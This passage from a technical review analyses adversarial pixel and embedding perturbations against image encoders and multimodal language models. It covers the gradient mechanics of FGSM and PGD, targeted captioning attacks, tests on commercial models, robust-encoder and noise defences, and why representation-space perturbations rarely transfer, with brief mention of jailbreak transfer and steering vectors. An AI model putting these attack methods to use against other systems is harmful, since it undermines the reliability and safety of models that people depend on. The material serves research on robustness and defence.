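### The zero gradient at the clean image

The distance from the clean embedding doesn't work with plain FGSM. If J is the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the pixels, the gradient of the squared distance is

2Jᵀ(f(x + η) − f(x))

At the clean image, η is zero, so the difference in brackets is zero and so is the gradient at every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, and FGSM returns the clean image whatever the value of ε. The distance is at its minimum there, and a smooth function has a zero gradient at its minimum. Cosine similarity to the clean embedding has the same problem, because it is at its maximum. (So did the loss in virtual adversarial training on text.)

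After a tiny random displacement r, the gradient is about 2JᵀJr. Multiplying by JᵀJ strengthens the parts of r to which the encoder is most sensitive, so the gradient is a better guide than r, but it still depends on r. Suppose an image has two pixels, and changing them by a and b grey levels changes its embedding by (a + b, (a − b)/2). The table shows one sign step with ε = 8 from three starting points.

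| Starting change (a, b) | Gradient of the squared distance | Change after the step | Distance from the clean embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.01, −0.004) | (0.019, 0.005) | (8, 8) | 16 |
| (0.01, −0.01) | (0.010, −0.010) | (8, −8) | 8 |

The second start leads to the best corner of the box, and the third leads to a corner that moves the embedding only half as far. If the starting noise is drawn uniformly from a small square, about one start in five leads to a weaker corner.

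Zini and colleagues start their untargeted attack from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one millionth of the pixel range, though they don't say they do this to avoid the zero gradient. Noise this small still changes the pixel values in 32-bit arithmetic, but in the 16-bit arithmetic that researchers often use to save memory, almost every pixel would round back to its clean value. The gradient would then be zero again, and an evaluator who missed this might conclude that the model was robust.

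A target also solves the problem, because the gradient at the clean image is then 2Jᵀ(f(x) − h), which is generally not zero. However, a full step can overshoot. Suppose the attacker of the two-pixel image wants to change its embedding by (6, 10), so the target is 11.7 from the clean embedding. Following the gradient at the clean image means brightening both pixels, and a step of 8 leaves the embedding further from the target, at a distance of 14.1. The basic iterative method, with steps of one grey level, reaches a pixel change of (8, −4) after nine steps and reduces the distance to 4.5, the smallest possible within the box.

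### Perturbed features as a training aid

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced VILLA, a method that perturbs both image and text embeddings to train models rather than attack them, in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*. A separate, fixed object detector picked out regions of each picture and described each region with a list of numbers, called its features. The models processed these features instead of pixels.

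VILLA perturbs the image-region features and the word embeddings separately, computing a loss for each while leaving the other unchanged. Like perturbed word embeddings, the perturbed image features may not correspond to any real input. Gan and colleagues accepted this because they wanted better accuracy on ordinary inputs, not protection from attackers.

VILLA starts each perturbation from random noise and takes several steps along the normalised gradient rather than its sign, so it is an iterative version of the fast gradient method. It updates the weights as FreeLB, the earlier method for text, does. It also penalises any difference between the model's predicted probabilities on clean and altered inputs. This penalty has zero gradient at the clean input, so the random start is useful here too.

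Gan and colleagues applied VILLA to UNITER, one of the best models of the time, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. The large model's score rose from 74.02 to 74.87 on a test of questions about pictures, and from 62.8 to 65.7 on a test of commonsense reasoning about scenes. Only the last 75,000 of its 500,000 pretraining updates used perturbations. The number of updates was the same with and without VILLA, but training with VILLA used more computation because each adversarial update requires several passes through the network.

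### Attacks on encoders and captioning models

From 2023, several groups studied whether small pixel changes could control what a multimodal model writes. Zhao, Pang and colleagues considered an attacker who wants the model to produce a particular description but can't access its parameters, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). They computed perturbations on public encoders and tested them on other models.

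They compared two targets, the embedding of the desired text and the embedding of a picture that an image generator had made from that text. They used PGD for both, so these results come from an iterative attack. The table gives the similarity between images and the desired text, measured by the encoder under attack.

| Encoder | Unrelated photograph | Generated picture | Photograph perturbed towards the picture | Photograph perturbed towards the text |
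|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 0.094 | 0.261 | 0.239 | 0.576 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 0.142 | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.570 |
| BLIP | 0.138 | 0.286 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.037 | 0.302 | 0.294 | 0.502 |
| ALBEF | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.091 | 0.451 |

The encoder gave a photograph perturbed towards the text a far higher matching score than a picture that showed what the text described, more than four times as high on ALBEF. Such a score probably depends on details of that encoder, so another might not reproduce it. Zhao and colleagues tried pictures as targets partly because earlier research suggested that these models treat a sentence much like an unordered bag of words, which would make similarity between image and text an unreliable guide.

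Zhao and colleagues report that the perturbations transferred at a high rate to five larger models, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and that querying the attacked model improved the results further. In one example, BLIP-2 described a perturbed picture of an avocado-shaped armchair as a pencil drawing of a sports car.

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, studied attackers with full access to the model. According to Zini and colleagues, Schlarmann and Hein ran targeted and untargeted attacks on models such as OpenFlamingo by computing gradients through the entire model, including the language part. This approach is also iterative and requires a lot of computation.

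Zini and colleagues' attack on the encoder alone takes 50 steps. They call it the iterative form of FGSM, but in their pseudocode each step follows the gradient itself, not its sign. For targeted attacks, they paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random with other photographs and tried to make each model describe the second picture when given the first. They used a separate language model to judge whether the descriptions matched. The table gives success rates.

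| Model | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

As with ordinary classifiers, making a model give a wrong answer was much easier than making it give one chosen answer. Phi-3.5-Vision almost never produced the chosen description, but its description stopped matching the original for 93% of the photographs. These values of ε are large, since 0.05 is about 13 grey levels and 0.20 is 51. There was also no comparison with random noise of the same size, so some of the untargeted successes may come from ordinary damage to the picture.

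Much smaller changes can be enough for an attacker who uses the whole model. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues limited the change to between 0.002 and 0.005, or about half a grey level to 1.3 grey levels, and took 1,000 steps from a tiny random start. Their attack pushes the embeddings in every layer away from their clean values. It also pushes them towards directions that the next layer shrinks, so that information about the picture fades as it passes through the model. On Qwen2.5-VL, this lowered the similarity between the clean and altered answers by 8–20% more than the best competing attack did, but on Gemma 3 by less than 1% more. (These percentages come from a measure of similar meaning. A measure of word overlap showed larger differences.)

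In this explanation, unlike the 2014 account, part of the damage comes from information that the network loses. In the experiments, ordinary untargeted attacks also moved embeddings towards these shrinking directions, although no term in the loss encouraged this. But at such small values of ε, saving the image in 8-bit form could erase or alter much of the perturbation.

The language of the caption appears to matter little to the attack. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, perturbed images to raise the loss on captions in one of twelve languages and then questioned the models in the others. The images caused errors across languages in both open models they attacked, PALO and PARROT. This may be because the perturbations mostly damage the image embeddings, which the model uses for every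 language.

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), compares the experiments in 65 peer-reviewed works. Of these, 58 involve image or video inputs and only 9 involve audio. Twenty focus mainly on attacks that make the model's output incorrect, and most of the rest cover attacks that bypass safety training, take control of the model's behaviour or corrupt its training. The attacker has no access to the model's parameters in 36 of the works and full access in 16.

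### A test on five commercial models

In November 2025, Niu and colleagues reported testing whether perturbations made on image classifiers also affect commercial multimodal models. They used three ImageNet classifiers with no language component (a ResNet-50, Inception v3 and a vision transformer) to make the perturbations. They ran momentum FGSM, several later methods and their own gradient-guided method, changing each pixel by at most 16 grey levels.

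Each multimodal model received pictures, each with its correct label, and classified each pair as matching or not. The table gives the percentage of pairs it classified as matching.

| Perturbation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 68.3 | 79.18 |
| Momentum FGSM | 77.0 | 77.3 | 81.8 | 76.5 | 61.0 | 74.72 |
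| Best earlier method | 56.2 | 49.0 | 69.6 | 64.1 | 45.1 | 56.80 |
| Niu and colleagues' method | 43.1 | 37.8 | 61.1 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 47.54 |

Momentum FGSM lowered the average by less than five percentage points and had almost no effect on GPT-4o. When Niu and colleagues attacked six other image classifiers using the same three source models, momentum FGSM succeeded on 37–73% of the images and their own method on 89–98%. The two tests count success differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the multimodal models were much harder to fool with these perturbations than the classifiers were.

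All the attacks in the table are iterative. The test did not include plain FGSM, so the effect of a single step on these models remains unknown.

Because the test uses a yes-or-no format, a model counts as wrong if it rejects the correct label, even if it has not mistaken the object for anything else. The models had instructions to be strict, and they rejected about a fifth of the labels for unaltered pictures. A perturbation of 16 grey levels can be visible, so some of the rejections may be reactions to a noisy picture, and the test did not include random noise of that size to check this. But noise can't explain the differences between the attacks, which all had the same limit on perturbation size.

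In a separate test, the pictures had a larger effect on four commercial image-labelling services. The services' average accuracy was 60.28% on clean pictures, 31.05% under momentum FGSM and 15.55% under Niu and colleagues' method. The perturbations may have transferred better because these services do much the same job as the source classifiers.

The five multimodal models were 2024 versions, which their makers have since replaced. The percentages may be higher or lower for newer models, so these results apply only to that generation.

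### Robust image encoders

If most of the damage starts in the image encoder, a more robust encoder should protect the whole model. Robust CLIP, a 2024 project by Schlarmann, Hein and others, retrains CLIP's image encoder with a method called FARE. Training perturbs each picture to move its embedding as far as possible from the one the original CLIP gives the clean picture, then adjusts the encoder to reduce that distance. Because the embeddings of clean pictures hardly change, developers can put the new encoder into an existing multimodal model without retraining the language part.

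In this method, too, the gradient at the clean picture is zero when training begins. The new encoder is still identical to the original, so the distance between their outputs is at its minimum, zero, and the perturbation needs a random start.

Malik, Naseer and Khan compared several encoders inside LLaVA in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026). They retrained the FARE encoder at a higher resolution, so their figures for it are not those of the original project. They also tested encoders from AdvXL, a project that trained image-text encoders on adversarial examples from the start, using web-scale data.

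The table gives average results at ε = 8/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how well a caption agrees with captions written by people, and it can exceed 100. "Answers" is the percentage of questions about pictures that the model answered correctly. The basic attack takes 100 steps to raise the loss on one correct caption or answer. The strong attack tries several correct captions or answers, and attacks the remaining difficult pictures again with more precise arithmetic.

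| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions: clean | Captions: basic attack | Captions: strong attack | Answers: clean | Answers: basic attack | Answers: strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| Trained adversarially on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 19.1 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL image-text encoder | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |

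On clean pictures, FARE lowered the caption score by 12.7 points and accuracy by 6 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 42.9% to 31.0% on questions about text in a picture but did not fall on questions from blind users (the VizWiz dataset). The AdvXL encoder lost much less on clean pictures, and its caption score under the strong attack was about three times FARE's.

FARE, like many defended classifiers before it, looked much better under the basic attack than under the strong one, which cut its caption score from 39.0 to 13.0.

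Malik and colleagues argue that FARE's requirement to stay close to CLIP's embeddings limits its robustness. Their comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the AdvXL encoder was also adversarially trained on far more data. The ImageNet-only encoder's poor results suggest that, besides resisting perturbations as a classifier, an encoder must have learned from text. However, that encoder was also smaller than the AdvXL encoder, which may have contributed to its poor results.

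### Adversarial training of the whole model

Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA itself on perturbed images. They computed the perturbations with three PGD steps through the full model, using ε = 4/255, to raise the loss on the correct answer. During training, they updated the projection module and the language model.

This failed with the ordinary CLIP encoder. The clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and clean accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, and both were zero under the strong attack. The language part apparently could not learn to compensate for image embeddings that change so much under a small perturbation.

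With the AdvXL encoder, the training raised the caption score under the strong attack at 8/255 from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean pictures, it lowered the caption score from 96.1 to 92.1 and accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. The encoder had to stay fixed, because when the group updated it too, the caption score under attack dropped to 35.1.

They also varied the number of steps used to make the training perturbations, which gives a direct comparison between one step and several.

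| Training perturbations | Captions, strong attack | Answers, strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 25.9% |
| One step | 42.1 | 27.3% |
| Three steps | 43.5 | 30.2% |
| Five steps | 42.7 | 29.8% |

One-step training gave only about a quarter to a third of the improvement that three-step training gave. Unlike some one-step training of image classifiers, it did not collapse under a strong attack, but the fixed encoder here was already robust. The tests used 500 images per dataset, so differences as small as the one between three and five steps may be due to chance.

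### Adding noise when the model is used

Robust encoders take a lot of computation to train, so Malik and colleagues also tested a defence that needs less, which adds random noise to every picture before an ordinary LLaVA processes it. The noise raised LLaVA's performance under attack from nearly zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and hardly changed its performance on clean images.

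They explain this by comparing image embeddings. The embedding of an attacked picture had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with that of the clean picture, and adding noise raised it to 0.71. The perturbation had moved the embedding to an unstable position, and noise moved it part of the way back. In the adversarially trained model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so there was little to correct.

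The defence still worked when the attacker expected noise and averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the picture. It failed against an attacker who knew everything about the defence and adapted the attack to it. A warning in the prompt that the picture might have been altered helped an ordinary LLaVA only slightly under the strong attack.

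## From 2024: why perturbations of internal representations rarely transfer

Perturbed pictures often fool image classifiers other than the ones used to make them. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in multimodal language models, using pictures meant to control what a model writes. The pictures worked on the models used to make them but had little or no effect on others unless the models were highly similar. The researchers did not claim that transfer is impossible.

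In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that input-space perturbations can transfer between models, while representation-space perturbations transfer only if the models' representations are geometrically aligned. An input-space perturbation (they say "data-space") changes the picture or text that every model receives, whereas a representation-space perturbation changes numbers inside one model, such as the output of a hidden layer.

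The distinction depends on where the attacker makes the change, not where they measure the loss. For example, *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes attacks that aim at a classifier's internal features but change only pixels. Its targeted examples did over 30% better than competition-winning methods.

### Two networks that compute the same function

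Gupta and colleagues start with a network A that turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and computes the score w·φ(x). A second network, B, has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. B's score is

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x)

The two networks give the same score for every input, including every altered one, so an input perturbation harms both equally.

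If the attacker instead adds the same δ to both representations, A's score changes by w·δ and B's by w·(Qδ). In this example, Q is a quarter turn in two dimensions, and a score below zero is an error:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the input | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Weights | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Clean score | 4 | 4 |
| Score after adding (−1, −2) | −1 | 4 |
| Score after adding (−3, −1) | −1 | −1 |

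The perturbation (−1, −2) points directly against A's weights, so it lowers A's score more than any other perturbation of that length, but it has no effect on B.

The last row shows that one condition in the paper is too strict. According to Gupta and colleagues, the harm is equal if and only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, meaning the two networks have the same weights. This condition is necessary only if the harm must be equal for every δ. For a single δ, w·(Qδ) = w·δ is enough, and (−3, −1) satisfies this although the weights differ. This perturbation points in the opposite direction to the sum of the two weight vectors, so an attacker with access to both networks could fool both with a perturbation about 41% longer.

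### The effect of a random rotation

Suppose Q is a random rotation or reflection, with every orientation equally likely. The attacker takes the best step of a given Euclidean length against A. The share of the harm that reaches B is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. It averages zero, because the step is as likely to help B as to harm it. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

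√(2/(πH))

This is 8% for H = 100, 2.5% for H = 1,000 and 1.2% for H = 4,096, the length of the representations in several language models with seven or eight billion parameters.

In Gupta and colleagues' formula, the harm that transfers falls in proportion to 1/√H, so it takes four times as many dimensions to halve it. They write that it falls exponentially with H, which is true of the probability that a large share of the harm transfers. By their bound, the chance that at least 10% transfers is at most 1.4% for H = 1,000 and about three in a billion for H = 4,096.

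The argument in effect applies Demontis and colleagues' cosine formula to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. In the model with A and B, the score is linear in the representation, so the cosine determines the result. In a real network, several nonlinear layers may follow the perturbed one, and a large perturbation can do damage that the cosine does not predict, as large pixel perturbations do on ImageNet.

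### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

To test the idea on classifiers, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, each with about 95% accuracy. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network classify them all as another chosen class. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the output of layer 1, 5, 7 or 9. They computed each perturbation on one, three, five or seven networks and tested it on the rest.

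Pixel perturbations fooled the other networks about as often as they fooled their source networks, or slightly less often. Hidden-layer perturbations fooled their source networks but had little or no success on the others, although those at layer 1 occasionally transferred. A larger ε made the attack stronger on the source networks but did not improve transfer.

Adding source networks did not improve transfer either, which fits the rotation argument. If seven networks have perpendicular weight vectors, a perturbation against their sum does 1/√7, or 38%, of the greatest possible harm to each, so a large enough ε could fool all seven. The harm to an eighth network with its own random rotation would still be only the tiny fraction given by the formula.

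The perturbation limits were large, with ε between 0.25 and 1 under the max norm. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.5 would let the attacker draw a clear outline of an object from the chosen class over every picture, and other networks might recognise it. If the group had normalised the pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.25, the limits would correspond to 16 to 64 grey levels. Pixel perturbations too small for people to see may therefore not transfer as well. An ε for pixels also isn't directly comparable with the same ε at a hidden layer, where the values have a different scale, although both kinds of attack did fool their source networks.

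A revised version from 2026, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that representation-space perturbations also fail to transfer between ImageNet classifiers.

### Transfer between aligned models

Gupta and colleagues likewise found that perturbations of a language model's embeddings rarely worked on independently developed models, although changes to the text itself can transfer.

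Perturbations did transfer consistently between 13 versions of one three-billion-parameter Llama model, which the group had made by training it further on three datasets. Many succeeded as often on another version as on the source. The average cosine similarity between two versions' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

The group also used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. CKA was above 0.99 for the related versions but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models. A high CKA therefore does not guarantee transfer. CKA ignores rotations, so it would be perfect for networks A and B, even though the perturbation (−1, −2) harms only one of them.

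Because the 13 versions started from the same weights, they have much more in common than the orientation of their representations. A test that better isolates orientation would be to rotate one layer's output in a trained network and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights. This leaves the network's final output unchanged, so any loss of transfer would have to come from the rotation.

A representation that resists copied perturbations may still be vulnerable to translated ones. An attacker who knows Q can convert the perturbation (−1, −2) for network A into Q⁻¹(−1, −2) = (−2, 1) for network B, which lowers B's score by the same 5 points. Researchers similarly translate steering vectors, which they add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors from Llama 3 models with one and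 three billion parameters could steer the eight-billion-parameter model, in most cases with effects similar to those of its own vectors. *PRISM* (2026) describes fitting a linear map between a smaller and a larger model from their activations on the same harmless inputs, because a direction cannot simply be copied between them. An attacker would need access to the receiving model's internals to use either method.

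### Whether real networks are rotations of each other

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) suggests that rotation is a good approximation in some cases. Lu, Chen and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks and ten ResNet18s on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Rotations and reflections of one shared representation explained 91% of the variance in the small networks' last hidden layer on CIFAR-10, and 89% on CIFAR-100. They explained less in the early layers and in the ResNet18s, the design Gupta and colleagues used.

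But a good fit does not mean that the rotations are random. In most networks, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which makes the directions of individual units special. Two experiments show where this matters. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) randomly rotated the output of an AlexNet layer and retrained the layers above it. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) rotated each layer's values before the nonlinear function. Retraining the later layers could not repair the damage, which was about as great as if the rotated layers had never been trained. The layer after the AlexNet rotation begins with a matrix multiplication, which can undo the rotation exactly, but not if a nonlinear function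 comes in between.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, tested whether separately trained networks use unrelated directions. They matched the units of two networks by how similarly the units responded to the same images, then gradually rotated one network's representation. The match worsened as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers, so the original directions were more alike than expected by chance. This held for networks with different seeds, designs or training data.

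But the match is far from complete. Brown and colleagues found that networks with different seeds did not learn the same set of directions, even when the networks were very wide. *Convergent Learning* (2015) had found a core of shared features and rare ones that appeared in only one network. When Brown and colleagues gave two networks the same frozen early layers, their later units matched much better. This may also help explain why perturbations transfer between versions of one language model.

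Even if networks A and B had identical units, the units could be in a different order, so a perturbation copied from A to B could change the wrong ones. If the order in B is random, the expected share of harm that transfers is m²/(m² + s²), where m is the mean of A's weights and s is their standard deviation. This share is zero if the mean is zero, and 20% if the mean is half the standard deviation. The rotation argument's conclusion can therefore hold even if its assumption about random rotations is wrong.

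Convolutional networks also differ from the assumption because each unit responds to a particular position in the picture, and a new random seed does not change that position. A more realistic Q would mix only the channels, the different features computed at each position. The typical share could then be as high as 10% with 64 channels, the usual number in the first layers of a ResNet18, and at most about 3.5% with 512 channels, as in the last layers. This might be one reason why perturbations at layer 1 transferred best.

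### Pictures are inputs too

Multimodal models take pictures as inputs, as classifiers do. If two such models computed the same function, they would respond identically to a perturbed picture, even if their internal representations differed. The rotation argument alone therefore can't explain why perturbed pictures fail to transfer between them.

Gupta and colleagues reply that a picture acts like a change to the language model's representation, because it arrives through an image encoder and a projection module. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* adds that text enters through a shared tokenizer, while different models' projection modules turn the same picture into embeddings that point in unrelated directions. In their measurements, no two models had similar image embeddings after the projection module, but models built on the same language model had very similar image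 embeddings by its last layer. Perturbations that the group computed and applied after the projection module did transfer.

However, input perturbations can transfer between image classifiers even though each has its own first layer, and between language models even though each has its own word embeddings. So a model-specific input layer isn't enough to prevent transfer. Whether a pixel perturbation transfers depends on whether the two complete models respond similarly to the same pixel changes, and the projection module is only one possible reason they might not.

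Differences between image encoders are another reason. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that different encoders weight different regions of the same picture most heavily, so a perturbation made for one may miss the regions that matter to another. The important regions also differed between an encoder alone and the full LLaVA model. Malik and colleagues found that pictures altered to cause any error transferred well between LLaVA models with related encoders, such as those based on CLIP. Transfer between different encoder families was limited, even when the language model was the same.

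Perturbed images can also transfer much more widely. Niu and colleagues' perturbations from ordinary image classifiers lowered recognition in unseen commercial models. But perturbing the input does not guarantee transfer. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), plain PGD perturbations transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers and more strongly between adversarially trained ones, which were sensitive to similar changes. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, attributes weak transfer mainly to differences in decision boundaries and features. It also lists the shared embedding space of image-text encoders as an aid to transfer. Alignment therefore seems to matter for input-space perturbations as well.

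Another difficulty is that researchers had also found poor transfer between early-fusion models, which process images and text in one network without a separate projection module. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models' representations of images are dissimilar too, but they tested only models with a projection module.

### Any error or a chosen answer

Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of success. Niu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a commercial model rejected a correct label for any reason. The 2024 studies required an image to produce a particular kind of answer to many different questions. Even between the ImageNet classifiers of 2016, attacks transferred far less often when they had to produce a chosen label than when any error was enough.

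For text, this difference can be much larger because the attacker needs a whole series of tokens. Suppose a perturbation gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.99 on the source model. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the probability per token is still 0.5 on the receiving model, the probability of the whole answer is only about 0.1%. Much of the perturbation's effect has transferred, but the attack would almost always fail a test that requires the exact answer.

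Results on commercial models show a similar gap between partial and complete transfer. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compares attacks that try to make a model describe a different picture. One comparison covers six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When success required a similarity of 0.9 to the target, four earlier methods never succeeded and a fifth succeeded 0.3% to 3.1% of the time. Yet the fifth method's average similarity was 0.27 to 0.43, compared with at most 0.06 for the others.

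Attacks can still succeed under the further requirement that one perturbation work on many pictures. *LAMP* (2026) reports success rates of 28.9% to 31.5% for one such method, X-Transfer, on captioning and question answering with LLaVA and MiniGPT. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes itself as the first study to combine this requirement with a chosen target on closed commercial models. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that other groups' successful image attacks often had easier goals than their own, and that it is unclear which difference matters most.

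In the classifier experiments, though, pixel and hidden-layer perturbations had to produce the same chosen class, and only the pixel perturbations transferred well, so the choice of goal can't explain the difference.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Several papers from 2026 apply related ideas to other settings but don't repeat the experiment on ten classifiers. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that ordinary-text attacks also transfer more often between models with similar representations, which makes the distinction between input space and representation space less sharp. *AnchorRep* (2026) bases a defence on the connection between similarity and transfer.

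*Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) cites Gupta and colleagues' account and studies models that map graphs from different fields into one shared space. Most of these mapping layers were no more fragile under a representation-space perturbation than an ordinary graph network. OpenGraph's layer was the exception, failing at a fifth of the perturbation size. These results show how easily a perturbation damages a single model, not whether it would transfer to another.
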